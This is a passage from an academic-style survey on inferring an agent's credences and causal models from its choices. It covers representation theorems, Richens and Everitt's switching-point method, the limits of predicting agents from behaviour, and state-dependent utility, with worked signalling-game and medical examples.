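Schenone avoids this by using bets on money and assuming that interventions don't change how much the agent values money. An agent treats one variable as a cause of another if changing the first changes which bets on the second it prefers, while interventions hold all other variables fixed. For example, suppose we fix the signaller as weak. If it would rather bet on an attack when forced to retreat and on no attack when forced to defend, it treats its move as a cause of the attack.

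Three further axioms connect these causes with information. The first is that causation must not run in circles. The second is that an agent predicting a variable must always be willing to pay something to learn about the variable's direct causes, unless it already knows or has fixed them. The third is that if neither of two variables directly causes the other, an agent that knows the direct causes of both must not pay to learn one variable in order to predict the other. Schenone proves that, given some background assumptions, the axioms hold exactly when a causal graph represents the preferences, and that there is only one such graph. One of these assumptions is that no combination of values has probability zero, which an agent violates if it is certain of the equilibrium in which the signaller always defends.

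Ellis and Thysen assume that the agent has much less control over the world and can choose only its own action. The agent takes its probabilities from a dataset and uses a fixed causal graph to estimate the effect of each action. In their example, a doctor chooses between treatments for Alzheimer's disease using records of patients' plaques and tangles, two kinds of brain abnormality.

| | No tangles | Tangles |
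|---|---|---|
| Share healthy, no plaques | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Share healthy, plaques | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Among patients who receive treatment A, almost none have plaques and a quarter have tangles. Among those who receive treatment B, almost all have plaques and three quarters have tangles. If the doctor thinks the treatment affects tangles, she expects 50% of patients to be healthy with A ($\tfrac34 \times 0.6 + \tfrac14 \times 0.2$) and 40% with B, so she prescribes A. If she thinks tangles were there first and influenced which treatment patients got, she uses the overall rate of tangles, one half, for both treatments. She then expects 40% to be healthy with A and 50% with B, so she prescribes B. Her choice reveals which of these two causal graphs she believes.

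An analyst who can freely choose the datasets can learn much more. Suppose the doctor is indifferent between the treatments whenever plaques are unrelated to everything else in the data, however strongly the treatments correlate with health. Then every causal route from treatment to health in her graph must pass through plaques. Ellis and Thysen prove that choices determine the confounders and the shortest causal routes to the outcome, but not the rest of the graph, when any two direct causes of a variable are themselves directly linked. For example, a doctor who thinks that plaques harm health partly by causing tangles chooses exactly as she would if she thought that they harmed it only directly.

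None of these theorems is yet a practical way to infer someone's beliefs. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) points out that the methods of Halpern and Piermont and of Schenone need an impractically large number of choices, while that of Ellis and Thysen assumes that people fit their model to the data without mistakes. The first problem arises even in tiny games. If strength, move and attack are the only variables, there are eight complete situations and nine possible interventions on the move and the attack, including doing nothing. A conditional action picks one intervention for each situation, so there are $9^8$, or about 43 million, conditional actions.

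Some evidence suggests that people's causal beliefs have roughly the right form. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants gave their beliefs about the effects of interventions on three variables. These beliefs were about three times closer to the best-fitting mixture of causal graphs than to a random benchmark, though the mixture left much of the variation unexplained.

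### Whether Savage's method works in games

Savage's theorem requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, but players in a game have only a few options. Suppose a state in the attack game specifies both the signaller's strength and its move, which gives four states. With two prizes, worth 1 and 0, there are 16 possible acts. The target has only four policies: attack always, never, only after a defence, or only after a retreat. None of these is a bet that wins exactly when the signaller defends, whatever its strength.

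We could add that bet, but in a game the "state" includes what someone else decides to do. Di Tillio turns Savage's omelette example into a game. Your wife, who prefers five-egg omelettes to six-egg ones, took six of the seven eggs in the fridge, knowing which one was rotten. The probability that the last egg is rotten now depends on whether she expected you to use it.

Aumann and Dreze show that even a side bet that leaves every Nash equilibrium in place can change what we should expect players to do. Two players each choose between two options. If both choose the first, each gets 1. If both choose the second, each gets 7. Otherwise they get nothing, so choosing the second seems obvious. Suppose each player also has a side bet that pays 8 if the other chooses the first option. Each player now gets 9 if both choose the first, and still gets 7 if both choose the second. If they choose differently,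 the one who chose the second gets 8 and the other gets nothing. Choosing the second is no longer obvious, and a well-known theory of equilibrium selection predicts that both will choose the first.

To observe which of two existing policies a player prefers, we have to restrict the player to those two, which raises the same problem. Suppose the signaller learned that the target must either always attack or never attack. The signaller's move could no longer influence the target, so the signaller would retreat when weak, and the target's credence about what weak signallers do would change.

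Mariotti (1995), in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality?*, concludes that elementary principles of game theory conflict with two of the least controversial axioms, namely that an agent can rank its options and that it prefers an option that does better in every state. Mariotti attributes this to a conflict between strategic reasoning and the framework of acts and states itself. Mariotti (1997), in *Decisions in games*, also doubts that Savage's axioms can justify attributing probabilities to players.

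*Subjective expected utility in games* (Di Tillio, 2008) offers a way to keep Savage's framework, including its assumption that every act is available in principle. Players also have preferences over bets on each other's preferences, over bets on those preferences, and so on. If the whole hierarchy satisfies Savage's axioms, it uniquely determines a player's utilities and its beliefs at every level, including its beliefs about what others believe.

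Measuring even simple credences requires the higher levels. In Di Tillio's example, one type of player thinks that the opponent will choose "up" with probability 5/6, and another thinks so with probability 5/8. If there are only two prizes, both types rank all bets on the players' choices the same way, because both think "up" is more likely. They differ on a bet about the opponent's opinions, because the second type gives probability 1/16 to the opponent being certain that the player will choose "right", and the first type gives this probability zero.

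This answers the complaint that players have too few options, but only by using hypothetical bets. Bets that nobody offers don't change the game, but they also give an observer no choices to look at. The theorem also excludes models with finitely many types, so it doesn't apply to the attack game without additions such as the coin.

Aumann and Dreze use only the strategies that the player really has, and assume that the player can compare them with lotteries whose probabilities everyone agrees on. After a defence, for example, the target might be indifferent between holding off and a 90% chance of a prize worth 1, which again gives a credence of 0.9. Aumann and Dreze prove that if the preferences satisfy the usual axioms for lotteries, and the player prefers whatever does better against every strategy of the opponent, then at least one set of probabilities represents those preferences. There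 may be more than one such set.

In the attack game, for instance, one target might be certain that the signaller will defend, whether strong or weak, while another thinks that weak signallers always retreat and strong ones retreat one time in nine. Before the game starts, both value never attacking at 0.9, attacking only after a retreat at 0.9, and each of the other two policies at 0.1. They therefore have the same preferences between policies, though the first is certain of a defence and the second gives it a probability of 0.8. Their valuations would differ only after they saw a defence, when the first would value not attacking at 0.9 and the second at 1.

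Aumann and Dreze also admit that they have no fully satisfactory way to observe preferences between strategies. They compare these preferences to mass or energy, which physicists don't observe directly but which have observable consequences. Tourky and co-authors instead define "Savage games", in which players have preferences over plans of action for each state, but no prior probabilities or numerical payoffs.

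### Is the probability a belief?

Even if exactly one probability function represents an agent's preferences, it doesn't follow that the agent believes anything to those degrees. Lyle Zynda (2000) made this point by representing the same preferences differently. He replaced each credence $p$ with $b = 9p + 1$, which runs from 1 to 10. The target's $b$ is then 9.1 for the signaller being strong and 1.9 for it being weak. These add up to 11, while certainty is 10, so $b$ does not obey the laws of probability. But a target that weights utilities by $b - 1$ instead of $p$ makes exactly the same choices. Zynda argued that if credences are real states of an agent, the agent's preferences can't show that they are probabilities.

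$b$ preserves the order of confidence, so the target is still more confident that the signaller is strong than that it is weak. But $b$ doesn't obey the laws of probability, so this is more than a change of units, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The difference matters because philosophers wanted representation theorems to settle, among other things, whether credences ought to obey those laws.

Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg (2011) add that real people's preferences often violate the axioms, in which case the theorems don't apply to them. Even someone who satisfied the axioms might have arrived at those preferences by a quite different mental process. Defining credences as whatever probabilities represent the preferences wouldn't guarantee that these "credences" explain what the person does or respond to evidence as beliefs should. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) reach a similar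 conclusion from the example of a Zen monk who has opinions but no preferences. They suggest treating credence as a basic concept instead of defining it by preferences.

David Lewis and Donald Davidson gave the most influential defence of a close connection between belief and behaviour. On their view, often called interpretivism, for a person to have a belief is for the best overall interpretation of them to include it. That interpretation has to make sense of more than the person's preferences. For Lewis, it should also attribute the beliefs and desires that the person ought to have, given their history and evidence. Davidson thought we have to interpret a person's words, beliefs and preferences together, and can do so only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true and consistent.

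An interpretivist can say that 0.9 is a better interpretation of the target than 9.1, because it uses a simpler rule of choice and matches how often the target has met strong signallers. The monk is also less of a problem, since he has looked across the valley and can tell us which mountain he saw. Meacham and Weisberg's point about the axioms is somewhat weaker too, because the best interpretation of someone doesn't have to fit every choice they make.

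Interpretivism tends to make agents look more reasonable than they are. Suppose a target attacks after a defence under the original payoffs. It might think that the signaller is probably weak, or it might enjoy attacking. An interpreter who knows that nine in ten of the signallers the target has met were strong will conclude that the target enjoys attacking. This will usually be right, but not if the target has drawn a foolish conclusion from its experience.

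## Recovering an agent's causal model from how its policy changes

To measure the target's credence in the attack game, we raised its payoff for attacking until it switched from holding off. We could instead have kept the payoffs fixed and made weak signallers more common until it switched. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt consider an observer who knows what the agent wants and sees its optimal policy under each of a large family of interventions like this one. They show that the observer can almost always work out the causal graph, and the probabilities, of everything upstream of the agent's utility.

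The family consists of mixtures of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a rule that ignores all other variables, such as "set X to 0" or "swap 0 and 1". A mixture applies one of several local interventions at random, with fixed probabilities. Local interventions can't create causal loops, so we can use them without already knowing part of the graph. An intervention like "make X copy Y" would create a loop if X were a cause of Y.

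### Reading a probability from a switching point

Suppose an agent has to guess whether X is 0 or 1 without seeing it, and gets a utility of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. If X is 1 with probability 0.7, the agent guesses 1. Now suppose that we force X to 0 with probability $q$, and otherwise leave it alone. X is then 1 with probability $0.7(1-q)$, so the agent should switch to guessing 0 when

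$$0.7(1-q) = \tfrac12, \quad \text{that is, when } q = \tfrac27.$$

An observer who doesn't know the 0.7 can run this calculation backwards from the switching point:

$$P(X=1) = \frac{1}{2(1-q)} = \frac{1}{2 \times 5/7} = 0.7.$$

If the agent had guessed 0 at the start, we would have forced X to 1 instead. Richens and Everitt estimate the switching point by trying many random values of $q$ and counting how often the agent makes each choice. An observer could also keep halving the interval that contains the switching point, which would locate it to within about a thousandth after ten choices.

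In the attack game, the same method gives the target's credence that the signaller is strong. If the signaller always defends and we intervene to make it weak with probability $q$, it is strong with probability $0.9(1-q)$. The target starts attacking at $q = 4/9$, which again gives a credence of 0.9. As with the change in payoffs, the target must know about the intervention, and the signaller's policy must stay the same.

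### From switching points to a causal graph

We now add a second variable, W, which the agent doesn't see. W is 1 three quarters of the time. X is 1 in 80% of the cases in which W is 1 and in 40% of the others, so X is 1 in 70% of cases overall. We can't tell from these figures whether W causes X or X causes W. To find out, we force W to each of its values and locate the new switching points.

| What we do to W | If W causes X: probability that X is 1 | The agent switches when we | If X causes W: probability that X is 1 | The agent switches when we |
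|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0.7 | Force X to 0 with probability 2/7 | 0.7 | Force X to 0 with probability 2/7 |
| Force it to 1 | 0.8 | Force X to 0 with probability 3/8 | 0.7 | Force X to 0 with probability 2/7 |
| Force it to 0 | 0.4 | Force X to 1 with probability 1/6 | 0.7 | Force X to 0 with probability 2/7 |

If forcing W moves the switching point, W is a cause of X. We can then also work out the probability that W is 1. The overall 0.7 must be a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.4, so this probability is 0.75. We can infer it even though the agent only ever makes guesses about X.

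The general proof works backwards from utility in the same way, first finding the probabilities of the variables that affect utility directly, then those of their causes, and so on. For each variable, the observer fixes all the others and checks whether changing one of them alters that variable's probabilities. This can take many interventions. With ten yes-or-no variables, there are 5,120 ways to choose one variable and set the values of the other nine.

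The theorem also covers variables that matter to the agent only as evidence. In the attack game, the signaller's move has no direct effect on the target's payoff, but it may indicate the signaller's strength. To find out how often weak signallers defend, we can intervene so that with probability $r$ the signaller is strong and defends, and otherwise it is weak and its policy chooses the move. If weak signallers defend with probability $p$, a defence is equally likely to come from a strong or a weak signaller when $r = (1-r)p$. The target therefore switches from attacking signallers that defend to holding off at $r = p/(1+p)$. This is 1/2 if weak signallers always defend, and 1/3 if they defend half the time.

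Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who decides whether to give painkillers to patients who may have either or both of two diseases. Nobody can observe the diseases directly, only their symptoms, but treatments can remove the diseases. By intervening on the diseases and seeing how the doctor's prescribing changes, an observer can learn how common they are and whether one causes the other.

### What the theorem assumes

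The observer must know the agent's utility function, which is often a demanding requirement. The observer also needs a list of the relevant variables that includes any common cause of two others. The agent's best policy must depend on the probabilities, because an agent with one option that is best in every situation would never change its policy.

Even then, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments. It can fail, for example, if a variable affects how much the payoff varies but not its average. Changing that variable makes no difference to an agent that maximises expected utility, so we can't infer the variable's effect from the agent's policy. The chance of such an exception would be zero if we chose all the probabilities and payoffs at random, but people who design games don't, and simple payoffs can easily produce exceptions.

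The result also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect any variable that affects its utility. In the attack game, this holds for the target, since attacking doesn't change the signaller's strength, but not for the signaller, whose move influences whether the target attacks. Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption could be dropped, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since extended the result to decisions like the signaller's, in a paper that *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites.

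The signaller also shows how simple payoffs can limit what we learn. Suppose the signaller is weak, and with probability $q$ we make the target hold off whatever the signaller does. Let $h_D$ and $h_R$ be the probabilities that the target would otherwise hold off after a defence and after a retreat. Avoiding an attack is worth 2 and retreating is worth 1, so defending is better by

$$2(1-q)(h_D - h_R) - 1.$$

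In the equilibrium where both types defend, $h_D$ is 1 and $h_R$ is 0, so the signaller switches to retreating at $q = 1/2$. It would switch at $q = 3/8$ if it thought these probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, but also if it thought they were 0.8 and 0, or 1 and 0.2. Only the difference between the two probabilities affects its choice, because avoiding an attack is worth the same after either move. No mixture of local interventions on the target's reply would reveal the two probabilities separately.

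The theorem's application to belief also depends on the agent knowing which intervention has taken place. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* studies agents that don't know this and have to maintain a joint belief about the current state and how the environment has changed. Such an agent's choices reflect both kinds of uncertainty. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent that can adapt without being told about a change could also adapt when told, by ignoring the information. Any knowledge needed to handle known changes is therefore also needed to handle unknown ones.

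### Agents that are only nearly optimal

Real agents make mistakes, and an agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. In the guessing game, an agent whose regret never exceeds 0.05 could switch anywhere between $q = 0.25$ and $q \approx 0.32$, so the observer would infer a probability between 0.67 and 0.74 instead of exactly 0.7. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret while the regret is small.

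Regret can also hide weak causes. Suppose we estimate from the agent's switching points that X is 1 with probability 0.72 when we force W to 1, and 0.68 when we force W to 0. With a regret of up to 0.05, both true probabilities could be 0.70, so W might have no effect. The method leaves out the arrow in such cases, so the recovered graph can miss weak causes but doesn't include false ones.

Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can use it to find low-regret policies for any utility function that depends only on variables in the model.

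Richens and Everitt tested the recovery method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a decision between two options and two hidden yes-or-no variables. Their simulated agents chose at random whenever the worse option was within the permitted regret. Even when the permitted regret was 30% of the original difference in expected utility between the options, the method found the correct causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. Richens and Everitt calculated the agents' best decisions from the true environments, so the results show that the method can work when agents make mistakes, but not that trained systems adapt this well.

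### Agents that can follow long instructions

In a later result, from *General agents contain world models*, the observer gives the agent goals, such as reaching one state and then another, and sees what it does. The agent has no fixed utility function for the observer to know. The result assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, and that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. It also assumes that for every goal of up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

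We can learn the probabilities by offering goals that the agent can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. We tell the agent either to press a red button and then have the door open on more than 70 of 100 pulls, or to press a blue button and then have it open on 70 or fewer. We can infer from the button it presses which result it is treating as more likely. By varying the threshold of 70, we can find roughly how often the lever works.

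For a transition with true probability $P$, the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.024 for goals of 1,001 steps. Relative to the true probability, the bound is much looser for rare events. For a transition that happens one time in a thousand, the possible error at 101 steps is nearly 0.005, almost five times the true probability. An agent can therefore be very competent and still have a poor model of rare events.

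Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's policy may reveal almost nothing if the agent can pursue only immediate outcomes. If we ask it to open the door on the next step, it will pull the lever whenever that is the best available action, whether the lever works 90% of the time or 10%. Its policy is optimal but places no useful limit on any of the probabilities.

This method recovers the probabilities of moving between visible states, so it doesn't apply directly to the target in the attack game, who can't see the signaller's strength. The earlier theorem, by contrast, can recover hidden variables and the causal links between them.

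### Whose model the method recovers

Both results assume that the agent performs well in the real environment, so the model they recover is approximately the true one. To learn about belief, we also want to know what happens when the agent is wrong.

Suppose the agent in the guessing game thinks that X is 1 with probability 0.8, when the true probability is 0.7. It will switch at $q = 3/8$ instead of 2/7, so the observer will infer the agent's credence, 0.8, rather than the true probability. Between the two switching points the agent makes the worse guess, and it can lose up to 0.125 in expected utility. If we assumed that its regret never exceeds 0.05, we would rule out an agent with this belief.

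The switching-point calculation therefore doesn't depend on the agent's model being true. The theorem's proof requires only that the policies are optimal in some causal model and that this model changes as the interventions prescribe. Instead of assuming that the agent performs well, we can assume that it maximises expected utility according to its subjective model. If that model meets the theorem's other conditions, the same procedure recovers it, including any mistakes it contains.

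The procedure can reveal false beliefs that have no effect on ordinary behaviour. Suppose W causes X, but the agent thinks that X causes W. If it knows how often each combination of values occurs, it still makes the best guesses in the original environment, even if it can see W. But if we force W to 0, it will keep guessing that X is 1 and be right 40% of the time, when it could have been right 60%. Its switching points will match those in the right-hand columns of the table, and the observer will recover the agent's false graph.

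The inference depends on the extra assumption about how the agent understands interventions. Suppose the agent correctly believes that X is normally 1 with probability 0.7, but thinks that our attempts to force X to 0 work only 80% of the time. It will switch at $q = 5/14$, and the observer will infer a probability of about 0.78. The observer could not detect the error from this result. If the agent thought that the attempts worked only half the time, it would switch at $q = 4/7$, which implies a probability of about 1.17. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the observer would know that one of the assumptions was false.

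It also matters how the agent arrives at its new policy. The theorem doesn't restrict this, so the doctor in the painkiller example could adapt by trying treatments and seeing what works. An agent that relearns its policy from scratch after every intervention may do very well without any prior beliefs about the effects. We could still recover an accurate causal model from its policies, but this would only show what the agent had learned from each altered environment. Richens and Everitt intend to show that an agent already has a causal model, which requires the agent to adapt without retraining.

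Even then, "has a causal model" means only that the agent's policies contain the same information as one. In principle, an agent could use a huge table that lists the best choice for every intervention and observation. This might be enough for belief on a dispositional account, but on a representational account we would still need to look inside the agent for something that represents the causes.

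### What behaviour in one environment leaves open

Observers usually can't intervene on every variable. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer from seeing an agent in only one or a few environments. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the observed environment. They call such an agent "grounded". The observer has seen the results of every decision in that environment, including the utility.

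Even with unlimited data of this kind, the agent's behaviour in a new environment can remain unpredictable. In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and a variable Z describes the patient's blood pressure. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart directly. The researchers describe two causal models, here called A and B, which agree about everything that happens normally. Suppose patients start taking another drug that fixes Z at 1. The last four columns show the outcomes the models predict.

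| Patient type | Normal Z | Normal outcome, treatment 0 | Normal outcome, treatment 1 | Z fixed at 1: A, treatment 0 | Z fixed at 1: A, treatment 1 | Z fixed at 1: B, treatment 0 | Z fixed at 1: B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
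| **Average** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Normally, treatment 1 is better on average in both models. With Z fixed at 1, model A gives expected utilities of 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0, while model B gives 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0. An agent with model A would therefore stay with treatment 1, while an agent with model B would switch to treatment 0. Since both models fit all the data, we can't tell which the system will do.

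The models can give different results because we have never seen types 2, 3 and 5 with Z equal to 1. The other two types already have Z equal to 1, so fixing Z at 1 changes nothing for them. We therefore know only that treatment 1 would give an average outcome between 0.4 and 1, and treatment 0 between 0.2 and 0.8. The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8.

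Bellot and colleagues generalise this reasoning in their first theorem. They call an agent weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one of its decisions, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains possible. Suppose an intervention fixes some variables at values $z$, and the agent observes $c$ before it decides. In the original environment, let $b_d$ be how often $z$ occurs under decision $d$, let $a_d$ be how often $c$ and $z$ occur together, and let $m_d$ be the average utility when they do. An observer can rule out a decision $d^*$ exactly when there is another decision $d$ for which

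$$\frac{m_d\, a_d}{a_d + 1 - b_d} \;>\; \frac{m_{d^*} a_{d^*} + 1 - b_{d^*}}{a_{d^*} + 1 - b_{d^*}}.$$

The left side is the lowest expected utility that $d$ could have in any model that fits the data, and the right side is the highest that $d^*$ could have. The term $1-b$ is the share of cases in which we haven't seen the values that the intervention imposes. For those cases, the left side uses the lowest possible utility for $d$, and the right side uses the highest possible utility for $d^*$.

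If the agent observes nothing before deciding, $a$ equals $b$ and the condition reduces to

$$m_d\, b_d > m_{d^*} b_{d^*} + 1 - b_{d^*}.$$

We could rule out treatment 0 in the example only if 0.4 were greater than 0.2 + 0.6, and treatment 1 only if 0.2 were greater than 0.4 + 0.6. Neither is true, so the system could choose either treatment. Suppose instead that Z was already 1 for 90% of patients, and that among them treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time, as in the table. After the change, treatment 1 would be worth at least 0.9 and treatment 0 at most 0.55, so the system would certainly choose treatment 1. With these success rates, we can rule out treatment 0 if Z is normally 1 for more than two thirds of patients.

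Knowing something about the agent's causal model can also help us predict its choices. If we knew that the agent thought no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and the outcome, we could predict its choice even in the original example. It would expect treatment 1 to work always and treatment 0 to work half the time across all patients, as they already do for patients with Z equal to 1. Bellot and colleagues show that weaker assumptions of this kind also narrow the bounds.

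The bounds get wider if the agent's model is only approximately right about the original environment. When Bellot and colleagues randomly sampled models whose probabilities could be off by up to 0.1 on a standard distance measure, the lowest advantage they found for treatment 1 was −0.55, compared with −0.4 for an exactly grounded agent.

### When the agent doesn't know what has changed

So far, the agent has known exactly what the intervention does. Suppose we tell the medical system only that something has changed in what determines patients' blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues prove that we then can't infer anything from its past behaviour about which treatment it will think is better. The advantage it expects one treatment to have over the other could be anything from −1 to 1.

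The system might believe, for example, that the change will switch every patient's Z to the other value, and that treatment 0 will then always work and treatment 1 never will. Nothing we have observed contradicts this strange belief, because we have never seen a patient with the other value of Z.

Telling the system a little more may not help much. Suppose it will treat older patients and knows that Z is 1 for 90% of them instead of 40%, but not why. Bellot and colleagues can then show that, for patients with Z equal to 1, the system thinks treatment 0 is better than treatment 1 by at most about 0.55. The lower bound on this advantage is still −1, so we can't rule out either treatment.

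### Beliefs about unfairness and harm

We might also want to know whether an agent thinks its decisions are unfair or harmful. These beliefs are harder to infer because they concern what would have happened to the same person in different circumstances.

On one account of fairness, a decision is fair to someone if the result would have been the same had they belonged to another group. To measure the agent's belief about this, Bellot and colleagues take the average utility the agent thinks people in one group would have had as members of the other, and subtract the average utility they actually have. If the actual average is $m$, the difference could be anything from $-m$ to $1-m$. For example, if $m$ is 0.6, it could be anything from −0.6 to 0.4.

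This range always includes zero, so behaviour can never show that the agent thinks it is being unfair in this sense. It also always has a width of 1, so behaviour can't show that the agent thinks it is being nearly fair either. However many people we have seen in each group, we have never seen how the same person would have fared in the other group.

Another account of discrimination counts only the direct effect of group membership, holding everything else about a person fixed. Bellot and colleagues show that behaviour does constrain the agent's beliefs about this effect. But the bounds always include zero too, so we still can't show that the agent thinks it is discriminating.

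Behaviour can sometimes reveal a belief about harm. Bellot and colleagues say that a treatment harms a patient if the patient does badly but would have done well under some baseline treatment. If the baseline works with probability $m_0$ and the chosen treatment with probability $m_1$, the probability of harm must lie between

$$\max\{0,\, m_0 - m_1\} \quad\text{and}\quad \min\{m_0,\, 1 - m_1\}.$$

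If the baseline works for 90% of patients and the agent chooses a treatment that works for 60%, the agent must believe it is harming between 30% and 40% of patients.

The paper's theorem gives different bounds, which are for the probability that both treatments would work. The medical example shows that these bounds can't be right for harm. Among patients with Z = 1, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Choosing treatment 1 therefore can't harm any of them, but the paper's formula puts the probability of harm at exactly 0.5.

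### Why the recovery theorems and the limits are compatible

The recovery theorem is consistent with the limits on predicting an agent's behaviour because the two results assume different observations. The theorem recovers the agent's whole causal model, but it requires the agent's policies under interventions on every variable. The limits apply when the observer has seen the agent in only one or a few environments and wants to predict what it will do in another.

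The results also assume different levels of competence. The recovery theorem requires the agent to do well after all these interventions, which an agent with a seriously false model usually can't. A grounded agent only has to be right about the environments in which we have observed it. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing a grounded agent in additional environments, where someone has already fixed some of the relevant variables, never widens the bounds and can narrow them.

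In the medical example, one more series of observations is enough to distinguish the two models. Suppose we fix Z at 1 with probability $r$, tell the system so, and see which treatment it chooses. If it has model A, it will always choose treatment 1. If it has model B, it thinks that treatment 1 is better by 0.2 when we leave Z alone and worse by 0.4 when we fix it, so the overall advantage of treatment 1 is

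$$0.2(1-r) - 0.4r = 0.2 - 0.6r.$$

It will therefore switch to treatment 0 when $r$ reaches 1/3. If we see this switch, we can rule out model A and calculate the 0.4, which we could not have learned from any amount of data from the original environment.

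## Separating what an agent believes from what it wants

The theorem that recovers an agent's causal model from its switching points assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function. Savage's method doesn't need this, but it assumes that each outcome is worth the same to the agent in every state. If we drop both assumptions, we can't tell how much of an agent's willingness to bet on an event comes from thinking the event is likely, and how much comes from valuing the money more if the event happens.

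### Why bets fix only a product

Suppose an agent thinks the probability of rain is 1/3, and money is worth twice as much to it if it rains, perhaps because it will need taxis. A pound paid only if it rains is worth 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 to the agent, and a pound paid only if it stays dry is worth 2/3 × 1 = 2/3. The agent therefore accepts the same bets as one that thinks the probability of rain is 1/2 and values money equally in any weather.

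Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that nothing depends on these particular numbers. Let $p(s)$ be the agent's credence in state $s$, and let $u(f(s))$ be the utility of the prize that a bet $f$ gives in that state. For any other probabilities $q$ that give every state some chance,

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) = \sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(f(s))\right].$$

The left side is the expected utility of the bet to an agent with credences $p$ that values a given prize equally in every state. The right side is its expected utility to an agent with credences $q$ that values prizes $p(s)/q(s)$ times as much in state $s$. The two sides are equal for every bet, so no bet can distinguish the two agents. If we assume nothing about how the value of money varies between states, we can infer at most that the agent gives a state some chance. If the agent doesn't care what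 it wins in a state, it may think the state is impossible, or it may have no use for money there.

Ramsey's method has the same weakness. Our agent's credence in rain is 1/3, yet rain passes his test for a credence of 1/2, because the agent is indifferent between getting the better prize when it rains and getting it when it stays dry. Ramsey required the agent not to care about the proposition itself, but Baccelli points out that this amounts to assuming that utility doesn't depend on the state, which the agent's choices can't confirm.

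Tsakas (2022) argues in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* that this ambiguity matters because we often want to know an agent's beliefs for purposes other than predicting its bets. Some theorists had considered the ambiguity harmless, since both descriptions of the agent predict the same bets. But an investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants to use the expert's opinion, not to predict which houses the expert will buy. Likewise, whether a signaller in a causal game has misled the target depends on what the target believes, which can't be determined from the product of its belief and its desire.

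### Mr Smith's bets

The best-known example comes from letters between the economist Robert Aumann and Savage, published in 1987. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. We want to know how likely he thinks it is to succeed, so we offer him bets on it. But his life would be very different without her, and money might be worth more or less to him then, so the bets he accepts might not depend only on how likely he thinks success is.

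*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes four ways the man might react to the woman's death. In each, £$x$ is worth $x$ to him if she lives. He thinks success and failure are equally likely, except in the ascetic case, where he gives success a probability of 2/3.

| If his wife died, he would be | Value of £$x$ to him then | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $\sqrt{x}$ | Different beliefs for different prizes |
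| Ascetic, and better off without money | $-x$ | Failure is less likely than something impossible |
| Devastated, and indifferent to money | The same for every $x$ | Failure is impossible |
| Downhearted | $x/2$ | Success has a probability of 2/3 |

In the cautious case, suppose he can bet either that the operation will fail, or that it will succeed and a draw with a one in five chance will also come up. The first bet wins with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 1/10. If the prize is £100, he prefers the second bet, which is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, while the first is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. If the prize is £9, he prefers the first, which is worth 1.5, while the second is worth 0.9. This violates Savage's fourth axiom, which requires that the size of the prize not affect which event someone prefers to bet on. The ascetic violates the third, because his preference for more money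 reverses when his wife dies. In both cases, the violation at least gives the observer a warning.

The devastated and downhearted husbands are more troublesome because they satisfy all of Savage's axioms. An observer who followed Savage's method would find exactly one probability for each husband, and it would be wrong in both cases.

Savage replied to Aumann that we should describe the outcomes more fully. Winning £50 with his wife alive and winning £50 after losing her are different outcomes for Mr Smith, with different utilities. But Savage's theorem assumes preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, so Mr Smith would have to consider an act that gives him "£50 and my wife is alive" if the operation kills her. Savage granted that the problem was serious, but wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

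### Preferences that go beyond choices

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed measuring utility separately, with lotteries in which the probabilities are part of the description. We ask Mr Smith to imagine two lotteries, each with two equally likely results:

- "£50 and she lives" or "nothing and she dies"
- "nothing and she lives" or "£100 and she dies"

The downhearted husband is indifferent between the lotteries, which shows that £100 is worth as much to him if she dies as £50 is if she lives. His opinion of the operation doesn't affect this, because the lotteries specify the chances. With real bets, he is indifferent between £50 if the operation succeeds and £100 if it fails. Since these prizes are equally valuable to him when he gets them, he must think success and failure equally likely. If we had skipped the lotteries, we would have inferred that he gives success a probability of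 2/3.

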